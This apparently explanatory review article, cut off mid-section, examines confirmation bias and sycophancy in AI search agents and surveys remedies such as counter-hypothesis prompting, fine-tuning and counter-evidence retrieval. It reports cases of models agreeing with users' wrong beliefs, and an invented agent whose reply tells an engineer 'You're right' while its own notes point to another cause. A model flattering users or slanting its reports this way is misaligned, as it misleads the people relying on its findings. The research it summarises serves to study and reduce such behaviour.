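# Making AI agents search for evidence against their own hypotheses

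## What confirmation bias and sycophancy look like in a search agent

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, chooses its own actions to complete a task. Many agents now do research, such as looking up medical evidence, checking claims in news articles, or working out why a company's website went down. Such an agent usually starts from a guess, its own or the user's, and can then collect and favor evidence that fits it. One proposed remedy is a disconfirmation step, which requires the agent to look for, or argue from, evidence against its current hypothesis before it answers. Developers have built several forms of this step, but researchers disagree about which ones work, and some doubt that looking for opposing evidence is the right habit.

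### Two forms of confirmation bias

Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour evidence that supports what one already believes. In biased search, people look mainly where they are likely to find support. In biased weighing, they give too much credit to the supporting evidence they already have or find reasons to discount the rest. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* describes clinicians who do both after settling on a diagnosis early. They order tests that would confirm it and hold contrary findings to a stricter standard.

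*Confirmation Bias* (Nickerson, 1998), a review of the psychological research, treats the bias as mostly unwitting. Unlike a defence lawyer who knowingly gathers only favourable evidence, someone with confirmation bias thinks they are being fair. People test hypotheses in a one-sided way even when they have no stake in the answer, as the psychologist Peter Wason found in 1960 with a puzzle about a hidden number rule. This matters for software because an agent can show the same pattern without a motive.

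Psychologists have measured biased search in people. *Feeling validated versus being correct* (2009), a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones), found that people moderately prefer information that agrees with their views to information that disagrees. The effect size was d = 0.36, or roughly a third of a standard deviation.

For weighing there is a yardstick, the likelihood ratio. Take a hypothesis H and an observation D. The ratio is

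p(D | H) / p(D | not H),

the probability of seeing D if H is true, divided by the probability of seeing D if H is false. An observation with a ratio near 1 is almost worthless as evidence, however well it fits H. Nickerson reports that people often consider only the top half of the fraction. They ask whether the evidence is what they would expect if they were right, and forget to ask whether they would expect it anyway.

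A language model may have no beliefs in the human sense, so researchers define its confirmation bias by its behaviour. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) defines it as a systematic tendency to amplify the framing or presuppositions of a user's prompt, even misleading ones. This definition is easy to test, but it covers much of what other researchers call sycophancy. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) stays closer to the concept in psychology. It has models propose hypotheses and choose which evidence to test, and it looks for bias in those choices rather than in how the models interpret the results.

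### Sycophancy and reasonable trust

Sycophancy is making an answer less accurate by shifting it towards what the user believes or wants to hear. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) sets three conditions: the user gives some cue about what they think, the response moves towards that cue, and the movement damages the model's independent judgement. Leaving out a correction or carrying on as if a false premise were true can count as sycophancy, but warmth alone does not. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites an experiment in which models from seven families agreed with wrong beliefs 63.7% of the time on average (range 46.6% to 95.1%) when the user simply stated an opinion ("I believe the answer is X").

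When an agent gives a wrong answer that matches the user's guess, the cause could be sycophancy. It could also be confirmation bias, if the agent took the guess as its working hypothesis and searched mostly for support. Or the agent may have trusted the user, which is often sensible, since the user may know things that no document contains. Good evidence sometimes supports a wrong answer, and Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that one should judge such trust by the support available when the model answered, whether or not the answer proved right.

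Their experiments suggest that approval-seeking explains less than people usually suppose. They took multiple-choice questions that four frontier models had answered correctly and added a claim in favour of a wrong option. The models adopted the wrong option far more often when the claim came from an apparently credible outside source, such as an expert or a lookup tool, than when it came from the user. In another test, the researchers told each model either that the user would see its answer or that only an independent grader would. The user's false claim shifted answers by a similar amount in both conditions. This is evidence against the idea that a model tailors its answer to whoever is reading, though training on human approval may still have produced the tendency to accept false claims.

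The troubleshooting agent in *LLM-as-an-Investigator* (Marozzo and Liò, 2026) treats a user's observations differently from their guesses. It can reason from an observation such as "The pump hums but does not start", while a guess such as "I think the non-return valve is faulty" only adds a candidate to its list of causes. Even so, when Marozzo and Liò added a plausible wrong guess to ten cases, the agent settled on that guess in two of them. Ten cases is a very small test, but the result suggests that labelling a guess as a guess does not always stop the agent from adopting it.

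### From query to answer

Language models can answer from what they learned in training, but that knowledge has gaps and stops at a certain date. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system fetches passages related to the question, and the model answers from both those passages and its training. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard form of RAG as a single pass in which the system retrieves passages and the model then reads them.

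A search agent has more freedom because it writes its own queries, chooses which results to open, and decides when to stop. *Agentic-R* (2026) describes the usual loop. The model reasons about what information it still needs, issues a query, adds the retrieved passages to its context, and repeats until it judges it has enough to answer.

Bias can enter at five stages: the query the agent writes, the results the search tool shows, the documents the agent opens, the weight it gives to their contents, and the answer it writes. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, added a user's guess to some tasks and logged the agent's behaviour from query to answer. Even with these logs, they describe the effect of the guess as compatible with confirmation bias, trust in the user or sycophancy.

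### An invented outage

In this invented example, an online shop goes down at 14:10, and an engineer writes to the company's search agent, "I think the database upgrade caused the outage, can you check?" The upgrade had finished at 09:30 and was harmless. The actual cause was a change a colleague made at 14:05 to the settings of the load balancer, which spreads incoming requests over the shop's twelve servers. The new settings sent nearly all requests to two servers, which ran out of database connections and filled their logs with database errors, although the database itself was healthy throughout. The agent can search logs, change records, chat messages and old incident reports.

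A search agent might begin with the query "database upgrade errors". This will find the upgrade notes and the error logs, but it will probably miss the load balancer change, because the record of that change contains none of those words. The query "all changes before 14:10" would have found both the upgrade and the load balancer change.

The search tool can also introduce bias. Many tools rank documents by their similarity to the query, and Ravishankara (2025), in *FVA-RAG*, notes that documents similar to a question tend to share its premise. The top results for a question about the health benefits of eating glass may be satire or old myths that mention health benefits, eating and glass. In the outage, the top results would be reports of earlier database upgrades that went wrong. Because this bias comes from the ranking formula, even an unbiased model would receive one-sided results. *Beyond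 Semantic Relevance* (2026) therefore argues that retrieval should supply evidence strong enough to counteract the user's bias.

Suppose the load balancer record does appear in the search results, but in fifth place. The agent sees a title and a line of text for each result, and opening a document takes time and money. An agent that opens the top three, finds three accounts of database trouble and stops is behaving much like people who search online. According to *Can “Googling” correct misbelief?*, they look at the first few results and tend to pick the ones that agree with them. The order in which the agent looks for evidence matters too. *Motivated explanation* suggests that even an open-minded person who looks for support first, and finds it, may then see little point in searching thoroughly for opposing evidence. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026), which concerns software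 faults in heavy vehicles, notes that agents similarly tend to stop at the first explanation that fits.

Now suppose the agent has opened everything, including the servers' database errors and a chart showing that the database answered at normal speed all day. In this invented example, the errors are 90% likely whether the upgrade or something else caused the outage, because servers short of connections log the same errors. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the errors shouldn't change the agent's confidence. The normal chart is 5% likely if the upgrade caused the outage and 90% likely otherwise, a ratio of 1 to 18. An agent that began 80% confident in the upgrade, at odds of 4 to 1, should end at odds of 4 to 18, or about 18%. An agent that counts the errors as support and dismisses the chart as a monitoring fault will end up more than 80% confident.

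Repetition can do similar damage. Four colleagues who repeat the engineer's guess in the chat add no evidence, but *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) found that in RAG, several paraphrases of one claim can outweigh a more varied set of documents.

Finally, the agent may read the evidence correctly but misreport it. Its notes point to the load balancer, but its reply opens with "You're right, the upgrade looks like the likely cause" and mentions the load balancer four paragraphs down as a possible contributing factor. This is probably sycophancy, since the slant appears only when the agent addresses the user.

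Some of these mistakes turn up in real diagnostic work. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models on failures in two cloud systems, over 48,000 runs, and used GPT-5 to label the reasoning errors in about 3,000 of the transcripts. Three of the errors are relevant here: settling early on one hypothesis, picking evidence arbitrarily, and failing to revise a claim that later evidence contradicted. Runs with any one of these errors were at least 45% less likely to reach the right diagnosis than runs without it. This is a correlation, and hard cases may produce both the error and the wrong answer. The models, which include Llama 3.3, are also well behind today's best. But the agents worked from system alerts and had no user's guess to defer to, so sycophancy cannot explain the pattern.

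*CloudIR-Bench* (2026) contains a case similar to the invented one. A model attributed a failed file upload to a generic "backend service, API, or database" issue, when the cause was a configuration change in a load balancer. Because databases are a plausible cause, an agent can arrive at the engineer's guess without being told it. To measure the influence of a user's guess, an evaluator therefore has to run the same task without it.

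### Four kinds of disconfirmation step

The simplest kind is an added instruction, such as the one Xiao and Yu tested, to "explicitly search for evidence against your current leading hypothesis" before answering. In self-critique, the model reviews its own draft answer without new outside information. Retrieval of counter-evidence treats the draft as a hypothesis and runs new queries meant to refute it. In Ravishankara's system, a second model then scores whether the retrieved documents contradict the draft. A separate critic is another model, or a separate call to the same one, prompted to argue against the main agent's hypothesis. The critic in Marozzo and Liò's agent names an observation that would weaken the leading diagnosis and a question that could reveal it.

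Researchers disagree about these steps largely because the steps would catch different mistakes in the outage. An agent that never saw the load balancer record can reread its draft repeatedly and still find it consistent with every document it has. Ravishankara raises this objection to methods that only check an answer against the documents already retrieved, and concludes that the checking step has to bring in new evidence.

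*From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* describes analysts that work in separate sessions with different diagnostic methods. Its ranking counts agreement on a cause as corroboration. That agreement would mean little if one analyst had already read another's conclusion.

Another option is to change the model instead of the search procedure. *BASIL* (2025) reports that fine-tuning (further training) significantly reduced sycophancy when it rewarded models for revising their beliefs as probability theory prescribes. If sycophancy comes from training, an extra step at the end of a search doesn't remove the cause.

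Deliberately searching for opposing evidence may often be the wrong test. Nickerson recounts psychologist N. E. Wetherick's 1962 objection that nobody can tell from a test alone whether a person chose it to support a hypothesis or to eliminate one. For example, searching for slow database queries after 09:30 may look like an attempt to confirm that the upgrade caused the outage, but finding none would almost rule the upgrade out, because it should have produced slow queries. A search for "evidence that the upgrade did not cause the outage" would probably return nothing useful, because engineers rarely write such documents.

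## The case for instructing agents to test against their own hypothesis

Adding an instruction is the simplest way to make an agent look for disconfirming evidence, because it needs no second model or separate round of retrieval. The argument for it is that people and models can often refute a wrong guess but choose tests that cannot do so. If so, a few sentences that change which tests an agent chooses may be enough. The best evidence comes from a puzzle in which the experimenter sees every test and knows the right answer.

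### Wason's number puzzle

In 1960 Wason showed 29 people the numbers 2-4-6, told them that these fitted a rule, and asked them to discover it. They proposed other triples, were told whether each one fitted, and announced a rule when they felt ready. If they were wrong, they could keep trying, for up to 45 minutes in total. The rule was three numbers in increasing order. According to *Failing to Falsify*, six people announced it correctly at the first attempt and 21 eventually did.

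Most people begin with a narrower guess, such as "even numbers going up by two", and try triples like 6-8-10 and 40-42-44. These are positive tests, cases that should fit if the guess is right. A negative test is a case that should not fit, such as 2-4-7. Only negative tests are useful when the guess is this narrow. The triple 6-8-10 fits both the guess and the true rule, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the answer doesn't help distinguish them. The triple 2-4-7 also gets a yes, which refutes the guess.

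Wason had people write down their reason for each triple, which let him divide the number of negative tests by the number of positive ones. The ratio averaged 1.79 for people whose first announced rule was right and 0.24 for everyone else. Among people whose first rule was wrong, it was 0.50 for those who got the second right and 0.19 for those who got it wrong again.

These figures don't show that negative tests caused the success, since a good reasoner may both test better and guess better. A low ratio also isn't always a fault, because a positive test can refute a guess that is broader than the true rule, as Klayman and Ha pointed out in 1987. To find out whether the choice of tests matters in this puzzle, an experimenter has to vary which tests are used.

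### Two instructions that helped people

Simply telling people to try to prove themselves wrong has had mixed results. *A Comparison of Disconfirmatory, Confirmatory and Control Strategies on Wason's 2-4-6 Task* (1984) notes that it had not improved performance in most earlier studies. *Training People to Think in Opposites Facilitates the Falsification Process* (Branchini, Burro and Bianchi, 2023) describes an experiment in which it did help, but *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason's rule-discovery task* (Branchini, Bianchi and Burro, 2025) calls the results controversial overall. Two less direct instructions have worked better.

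In the Dual-Goal version of Wason's 2-4-6 puzzle, introduced by Tweney and colleagues in 1980, people look for two rules instead of one. Triples that fit the original rule are called "Dax", all others are called "Med", and 2-4-6 is given as an example of Dax. The two versions are logically equivalent, but Gale and Ball (2006), in *Dual-goal facilitation in Wason's 2–4–6 task*, report a usual success rate of about 20% for the original and over 60% for the Dual-Goal version.

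One explanation is that people still make positive tests, but a positive test of their Med guess is also a negative test of their Dax guess. Someone who thinks Dax means "rising by equal steps" may think Med means "rising by unequal steps", try 2-4-7, be told it is Dax, and have to revise their guesses. Gorman, Stafford and Gorman (1987), in *Disconfirmation and Dual Hypotheses on a More Difficult Version*, observed this with a harder rule, "three different numbers". Searching for Med triples forced people to find the limits of the Dax rule, and 88% solved the puzzle, compared with 21% of a control group.

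Gale and Ball (2005), in *Contrast-Class Cues and Dual Goal Facilitation in Wason's 2-4-6 Task*, favour a different explanation. They gave 43 students the Dual-Goal version, had each test exactly ten triples, and varied only the example of Med. With 6-4-2 as the example, 17 of 23 students found the rule, compared with 4 of 20 with 4-4-4. Everyone who found it had tried at least one descending triple, and the students who succeeded heard "Med" no more often than those who failed. Noticing that direction mattered seems to have helped, and one well-chosen triple can reveal this even though ten badly chosen ones may not.

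The second instruction, Think-in-Opposites, turns that kind of noticing into a procedure. It differs from the consider-the-opposite instruction that Lord, Lepper and Preston tested, which asks people how their own judgement could be wrong. Branchini, Burro and Bianchi taught Think-in-Opposites with shapes to avoid giving hints about numbers. If all the shapes in the example have straight sides, the solver tries a set with curved sides. If that set also fits the rule, it doesn't matter whether the sides are straight or curved, and the solver can move on to another property. Applied to 2-4-6, the procedure leads the solver to try odd numbers, which fit the rule, and descending numbers, which don't.

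Of the 60 people who had the training, 47 found the rule within three announcements, compared with 22 of the 60 who did not. The relative difference was largest at the first announcement, when 27 trained people and 3 untrained people were right. Training slowed people down, but 95% of the trained group tried a descending triple at some point, compared with 60% of the untrained group.

The 2025 paper adds a group of 60 people who listed the properties of 2-4-6 and built test triples from them, without turning any property into its opposite. Only 38% found the rule, about the same as with no training, so paying close attention to the example is not enough. But the success rates for the other two groups (78.33% and 36.66%) are identical to those in the 2023 paper, so the two papers may not be independent evidence for the size of the effect.

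Think-in-Opposites is appealing for a search agent because it yields a specific test. In the invented outage, an agent might note that two servers were logging database errors. Looking for the opposite, it would check the ten servers that were not, which use the same upgraded database. If those ten are healthy, the upgrade is a poor explanation.

### The same instructions given to language models

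*Failing to Falsify* turns the puzzle into a game for language models. A model is given a starting triple that fits a hidden rule, then alternates between guessing the rule and testing a new triple for 45 rounds. It learns whether each triple it tests fits the rule but gets no feedback on its guesses. Every starting triple fits at least four rules. For example, the numbers −9, 55 and −71 are all odd, have mixed signs, include a multiple of 3, and have the largest number in the middle. Each of these four rules is the hidden rule in a separate game. There are 16 rules with five starting triples each, so each model plays 80 games under each instruction.

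To classify a test, a coding model turns the latest guess into a short program, which runs on the proposed triple. If the guess is "the second and third numbers are equal", 2-4-4 is a positive test and 2-4-6 is a negative one. One of the researchers checked 200 classifications by hand and agreed with 197. The ratio of negative to positive tests covers each game up to the first correct guess, or all 45 rounds if there is none.

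The scoring is generous because it counts a game as a success if any guess is right, even if the model abandons that guess a round later. A search agent must also decide which of its hypotheses to report.

Six of the eleven model settings used a thinking mode, in which the model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Under Dual-Goal, the model had to state both rules and received "DAX" or "MED" as feedback. The Think-in-Opposites prompt described the procedure in a few sentences and ended with a general rule to "test triples that both confirm and contradict your current idea".

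| Model setting | Success: no instruction | Success: Think-in-Opposites | Success: Dual-Goal | Ratio of negative to positive tests, same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Thinking mode** | | | | |
| Qwen3-8B | 21% | 36% | 40% | 0.15, 0.35, 0.55 |
| Qwen3-14B | 34% | 48% | 58% | 0.19, 0.26, 0.40 |
| Qwen3-32B | 41% | 61% | 60% | 0.14, 0.54, 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 35% | 46% | 50% | 0.32, 0.48, 0.61 |
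| QwQ-32B | 50% | 59% | 58% | 0.36, 0.37, 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 78% | 78% | 0.66, 0.75, 0.77 |
| **No thinking mode** | | | | |
| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 6% | 8% | 0.35, 0.30, 0.57 |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% | 29% | 13% | 0.72, 0.90, 0.41 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% | 36% | 10% | 0.50, 0.63, 0.46 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 21% | 38% | 20% | 0.37, 0.50, 0.53 |
| GPT-4o | 11% | 16% | 14% | 0.25, 0.17, 0.34 |

Without an instruction, every model made more positive tests than negative ones. The strongest evidence for giving instructions comes from thinking mode, where both instructions raised success for all six models without giving them new information about the rule or extra tests.

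The paper's summary reports that average success rose from 42% to 56%, but omits that these figures cover only the thinking models, with results for the two instructions pooled. Across all eleven settings, success rose from about 32% to about 39%.

Outside thinking mode, Think-in-Opposites raised the average by about 6 percentage points, with roughly half of the gain coming from Llama-3.3-70B. Dual-Goal lowered the average by about 6 points and did worst with Qwen3-32B. With no instruction, this model guessed the rule before any testing in 18 of the 80 games and found it through testing in 8 more. Under Dual-Goal, it guessed the rule at the outset in 8 games and solved none of the others, despite 45 rounds of tests in each. Having to state two rules made its first guesses worse. The feedback did not help it recover, and an instruction to test is of little use to a model that cannot interpret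 the results.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of these older models, made more negative tests without an instruction than any other thinking model. It also gained the least from having one, about 5 points. If that pattern holds, today's much stronger models would gain even less, at least on puzzles this simple.

### Whether less bias explains the gain

The researchers conclude that the instructions work by reducing confirmation bias, but several results don't fit that explanation. Some evidence supports it. Models that made more negative tests tended to succeed more often, and in thinking mode both the ratio and the success rate rose significantly under each instruction.

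When Qwen3-32B switched from answering directly to thinking first, its success rose from 33% to 41% while its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14. The two smaller Qwen3 models showed the same pattern. Better reasoning can evidently make up for a more one-sided choice of tests. The instructions may also have led to more reasoning, since most thinking models wrote longer answers when given them, and Qwen3-8B wrote about twice as much per turn under Dual-Goal.

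QwQ-32B's improvement is harder to attribute to longer output, because its success rate rose from 50% to 59% under Think-in-Opposites even though it wrote less. Its ratio barely changed, from 0.36 to 0.37, whereas Dual-Goal raised the ratio to 0.81 and the success rate to 58%. The overall ratio may hide a real change under Think-in-Opposites, because it mostly reflects unsolved games, which run for all 45 rounds. In the games QwQ-32B solved, the ratio rose from 0.66 to 0.91. That comparison is also uncertain, since the model did not solve the same set of games with and without the instruction.

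A separate check comes closer to isolating the effect of test choice. The researchers gave three thinking models a list of possible rules, told them that all were equally likely, and allowed only four tests. Think-in-Opposites roughly doubled the ratio for Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, but success stayed at 79% for the 14B model and rose only from 77% to 79% for the 32B model. Only Qwen3-8B gained much, from 69% to 78%. The researchers attribute the small gains to the game being easier, which left less room for improvement. Another possible explanation is that in the full game, the instruction helps models think of rules they would otherwise miss, which they don't need to do when the rules are listed.

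The results by type of rule support this. Averaging the paper's figures for the thinking models shows that Dual-Goal raised success on the three rules about positive and negative numbers from about 14% to 72%, but lowered it from about 65% to 57% on rules about properties such as being prime or a perfect cube. Most of Dual-Goal's benefit therefore came from those three of the sixteen rules. Perhaps having to describe the triples that don't fit drew the models' attention to the minus signs, much as the example 6-4-2 drew students' attention to direction. Think-in-Opposites gave smaller gains, but on every type of rule.

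The experiment has no equivalent of the group who listed properties without reversing them, so it cannot separate the effect of noticing new features from the effect of testing against the current guess. A developer who only wants more right answers can mostly ignore this. But it is a serious problem for anyone who plans to use the ratio to measure whether an agent is reasoning well, because an agent can make many more negative tests without being right more often.

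### Training the habit into a model

An instruction has to be in the prompt every time, and its wording has to suit the task. The researchers also tried to make the habit permanent. They recorded the tests a thinking model chose under Think-in-Opposites, then fine-tuned the same model to choose those tests when given only the plain prompt. The training data came from 1,600 games, including ones the model lost, and included none of the 16 rules used in the final evaluation.

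Qwen3-32B went from 41% to 64%, slightly above the 61% it had reached with the instruction in its prompt. Qwen3-8B went from 21% to 35%, which narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.053). It did much better when it learned from the larger model, reaching 59% after training on the tests that Qwen3-32B chose under Think-in-Opposites. But it reached 44% when it copied Qwen3-32B playing with no special instruction, so at least half of the gain from 21% to 59% came from imitating a better player.

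The researchers used a task from developmental psychology to test whether the habit carried over to other problems. Some objects, called blickets, switch on a machine when placed on it. The player must work out which objects are blickets and whether the machine needs any of them, all of them or exactly one. In 192 games with four or eight objects, adding the Think-in-Opposites instruction to the prompt raised the success rate of thinking models by an average of 9 percentage points and had no effect on the others. Fine-tuning on the number puzzle alone raised Qwen3-32B's success rate from 57% to 77%, still short of the 86% it reached with the instruction. Qwen3-8B went from 32% to 34%, a difference well within chance.

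In mathematics the pattern was reversed. The models attempted hard competition problems, were told when an answer was wrong, and had up to five more tries. Fine-tuning significantly raised the share of problems that Qwen3-8B eventually solved, from 33% to 60% on AIME 2025 and from 30% to 40% on Beyond AIME. Qwen3-32B went from 73% to 80% and from 52% to 54%, but neither gain was statistically significant (p = 0.69 and 0.75). The researchers suggest that it may have had less room to improve. Still, each model transferred the habit to only one of the two new tasks, which is weak evidence of a general skill.

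The mathematics test also leaves out the difficult part of self-correction, which is questioning an answer without being told it is wrong. In the test, the model is told, so it only has to try something else. Because the model never had to review a correct answer, the test could not show whether the training makes a model abandon answers that are right. On easier school problems with a single attempt, fine-tuning lowered Qwen3-8B's score by two points and left Qwen3-32B's unchanged, so the training did no broad damage.

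### Instructions that failed

A small pilot experiment published in 2025 was much less encouraging. Eleven well-known models had to discover ten hidden rules about lists of whole numbers, starting from three examples of each. The experimenters spent about seven hours refining the prompt, in which they repeatedly told the models to try to falsify their hypotheses and avoid confirmation bias. The models found 11% of the rules on average, and the best model found four of the ten.

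About a quarter of the failures were formatting errors, mostly by smaller models. According to the experimenters, the main reasoning failure was confirmation bias, which the prompt had warned against. Some models responded to contrary evidence by adding special cases to a hypothesis they should have dropped.

The pilot had no comparison group working without the warning, so it shows that the warning was not enough but not that it was useless. The pilot was also a harder test than the 45-round game, because only the final answer counted. Even so, the contrast resembles the one in the human studies, where telling people to disprove their ideas worked less reliably than giving them a procedure. A model told to "avoid confirmation bias" has to work out for itself what a good test would be, while Think-in-Opposites has it change one feature and see what happens.

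Older work on anchoring, a related bias in which people or models stay too close to the first figure they encounter, was even more discouraging. In *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, Lou and Sun (2024) asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o for numerical estimates, such as the temperature in Ottawa the following Sunday, after showing them someone else's prediction as a hint. They then tried four remedies with GPT-4 and GPT-4o on the twelve questions whose hints came from supposed experts. They had the models reason step by step, state general principles first, or review their own reasoning, or they told them to ignore the hint.

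None of the four remedies worked. In the Ottawa question, GPT-4o was given a prediction of either 60°F or 76°F. Its average answers under the two predictions were about 15 degrees apart with no remedy, and about 15.6 degrees apart when it was told to ignore the prediction. Some of this may have been reasonable trust in an expert, but a model that still follows a figure it was told to disregard is not obeying the instruction. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the result is mainly of historical interest, but it shows that a model can accept an instruction about its own bias without visibly changing its answers.

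Lou and Sun had more success when they showed GPT-4 both predictions at once. In eight of the twelve questions, the two predictions pushed its answer in opposite directions, and GPT-4 gave almost the same answer as it had with no prediction. In the other four, both pushed its answer the same way, and it stayed far from the no-prediction answer. In all twelve, the answer fell between those it had given with each prediction alone. GPT-4 seems to have averaged the two predictions, which corrected its estimate only when they erred in opposite directions.

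## The case for retrieving evidence against the draft answer

An instruction can change what an agent looks for, but not what the search tool returns. Every test triple in Wason's puzzle gets a truthful answer, whereas a search agent gets whichever documents rank highest, and these may share the assumption the agent is trying to test. Some researchers have therefore designed the retrieval step to run new searches for evidence against the draft answer.

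### How search results inherit a premise

Many RAG systems use a dense retriever, a model that turns the query and every passage into lists of numbers and ranks the passages by how close their numbers are to the query's. *Beyond Semantic Relevance* tests how misleading questions affect such systems, using 3,610 factual questions rewritten by GPT-4o. A third of them gained a wrong belief about a person or thing, as in "In Michelangelo's portrait that we call the Mona Lisa, who did the painting?" Another third gained a false claim about the topic, and the rest gained an irrelevant sentence. With Contriever, a standard dense retriever, a small model's accuracy fell from 45.8% on the original questions to 39.5% on the rewritten ones. But the small model also saw the rewritten questions when it answered, so retrieval may have caused only part of the drop.

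Their remedy retrains the ranking step without changing the queries. They trained a scorer to prefer documents that had kept another model's answer correct across several misleading versions of a question. Accuracy rose 13 points to 52.6% on the misleading versions and 8 points to 53.9% on the original questions. Much of the improvement comes from better ranking in general, since the original questions also benefited, and about 5 points are specific to misleading questions.

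Retrievers can also be biased toward particular answers. In *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026) tested eight dense retrievers on pairs of sentences that differed only in the answer they gave. Dense retrievers are adapted language models, so the researchers could measure which answer each one predicted. The more strongly a retriever predicted an answer, the more it favoured the sentence containing it, with correlations of 0.21 to 0.52.

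The pattern was weaker (0.13 to 0.30) when the expected answer appeared in a sentence about something else. For a question about a scientist's birthplace, a retriever that associates her with Paris might rank "she worked in Paris" above "she was born in Lyon". Real pages are messier than the templated test sentences, but a neutrally worded question still does not guarantee neutral results.

Commercial chatbots do badly on misleading questions too. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, asked four chatbots with live web search about recent news. Accuracy was 88% to 96% on ordinary questions, but on questions with a subtle false premise it ranged from 19% for GPT-5 to 70% for Grok 4. The researchers call this sycophancy at the retrieval level, in which a chatbot accepts the user's premise and searches for material that fits it.

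One of their examples points to a different fault, which closer reading would have fixed but more searching would not. A news article reported a figure of 53% from one organisation, but the question attributed it to another. A chatbot that found the right article would see 53% and might well choose it, although the correct choice was "insufficient information". Even noticing a false premise was not always enough, as Claude 4.5 Sonnet spotted 78% of them but got only 46% of the answers right.

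Better searches can help only where the searches are the problem, and that varies by model. When Xiao and Yu planted a wrong guess, GPT-5.6 Luna's main loss came from what its searches returned, while Qwen3-Next's came more from its choice of which results to open.

### FVA-RAG: searching for a refutation

Ravishankara's system, FVA-RAG (Falsification-Verification Alignment RAG, December 2025), begins like ordinary RAG, with GPT-4o writing a draft answer. It then uses the question and the draft to write "kill queries", worded to find refutations, retractions and cases where the claim fails, and runs them on the same collection of documents.

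Next, a smaller model, trained to judge whether one text contradicts another, compares the draft with each new passage d_j and gives a probability of contradiction:

p_j = P(contradiction | draft, d_j)

The draft's overall score is the highest of these probabilities, s = max p_j. If s is below 0.5, the system keeps the draft. Otherwise, GPT-4o writes a new answer from both sets of passages. It is instructed to acknowledge that the draft was invalidated, base the correction on the counter-evidence, and answer conservatively if the evidence is insufficient. In one example, the draft repeated the television myth that a defibrillator can restart a flatlined heart. In the revised answer, GPT-4o wrote that medical guidelines call for CPR instead.

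Taking the maximum makes the test sensitive, since one strong refutation is enough to trigger it. It also ignores supporting passages at this stage. If the contradiction model wrongly flags 5% of harmless passages, independently of one another, a correct draft has a 14% chance of a false alarm with three passages and 46% with twelve. Ravishankara allowed each system at most two retrieval calls of three passages each, which kept this risk down. An agent that retrieved more passages would need a higher threshold.

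The retriever's bias can also work against a correct draft. If the draft says that eating glass has no health benefits, a satirical page listing some benefits would contradict it.

Ravishankara compared FVA-RAG with two earlier methods that check evidence without deliberately looking for refutations. In Self-RAG (Asai et al., 2023), a model checks whether the retrieved passages are relevant and support its answer. Corrective RAG, or CRAG (Yan et al., 2024), checks whether the passages are good enough to answer from and can search again if they are not.

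The original Self-RAG is a model fine-tuned to make these judgements, whereas Ravishankara prompted GPT-4o to make them. CRAG's extra searches in this comparison could reach only the stored documents. Every method had the same model and search budget, which makes the comparison fairer, but neither older method was tested at its best.

The test used the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a benchmark built from common misconceptions, and two stored document collections, one standard and one with extra counter-evidence. In the table, a gained question is one that FVA-RAG got right and the other method got wrong, and a lost question is the reverse.

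| Collection | Other method | Other method's accuracy | FVA-RAG's accuracy | Questions gained | Questions lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Self-RAG | 71.1% | 79.8% | 133 | 62 |
| Standard | CRAG | 71.4% | 79.8% | 117 | 48 |
| Enriched | Self-RAG | 72.2% | 80.1% | 124 | 60 |
| Enriched | CRAG | 73.9% | 80.1% | 107 | 57 |

These differences are too large to be due to chance. But they are between two systems, not between FVA-RAG's drafts and its final answers, so they don't measure repair and harm rates. Ravishankara doesn't report the accuracy of the drafts or the results of a version without kill queries.

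The results by category suggest that counter-evidence does not explain the whole gain. On the enriched collection, Self-RAG answered 10 of the 21 questions about myths and fairytales correctly, while FVA-RAG answered 18 correctly and revised only 5 of its drafts. On the 26 questions about the paranormal, FVA-RAG answered 8 more correctly than Self-RAG and revised 6 drafts. Even if every revision turned a wrong draft into a right answer, at least 5 of these 16 extra right answers came from drafts that the disconfirmation step left unchanged.

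FVA-RAG's lead over both methods was larger on the standard collection, so the extra counter-evidence did not cause it. With the enriched collection, FVA-RAG revised 239 drafts instead of 200 but got only two more questions right.

The grading is another weakness. GPT-4o both wrote the answers and graded them against reference answers. All three systems had the same grader, but FVA-RAG's revision prompt called for an explicit correction. That style may get higher scores on a benchmark where the reference answer is often that a belief is a myth.

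TruthfulQA also suits the method unusually well. People publish rebuttals of popular myths, so a kill query has something to find, unlike in the invented outage. The questions also invite wrong answers, so a system that readily overturns its first answer risks less than it would elsewhere. On ordinary questions, weak checking of a question's assumptions makes answers worse, according to *Don't ‘Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026), and Ravishankara did not test FVA-RAG on them.

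*Beyond Semantic Relevance* provides some outside evidence on how much retrieval can add on TruthfulQA. A small model scored 34.9% with plain retrieval, 45.6% with Self-RAG and 47.0% with the retrained ranking step. The ranking step beat Self-RAG by 6 points on the rewritten questions but by only 1.4 points on TruthfulQA. The researchers attribute this difference to TruthfulQA's misconceptions coming from the model's training and not from the wording of the question.

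### CounterRefine: searching with the draft answer

*CounterRefine* (Huang and Deng, 2026) describes a more cautious system for questions with short factual answers. The system retrieves up to five web snippets and drafts an answer, then searches again with the question alone and with the question plus the draft answer. For questions about people, places, dates or numbers, it also searches for the draft answer alone. Each search adds at most five snippets.

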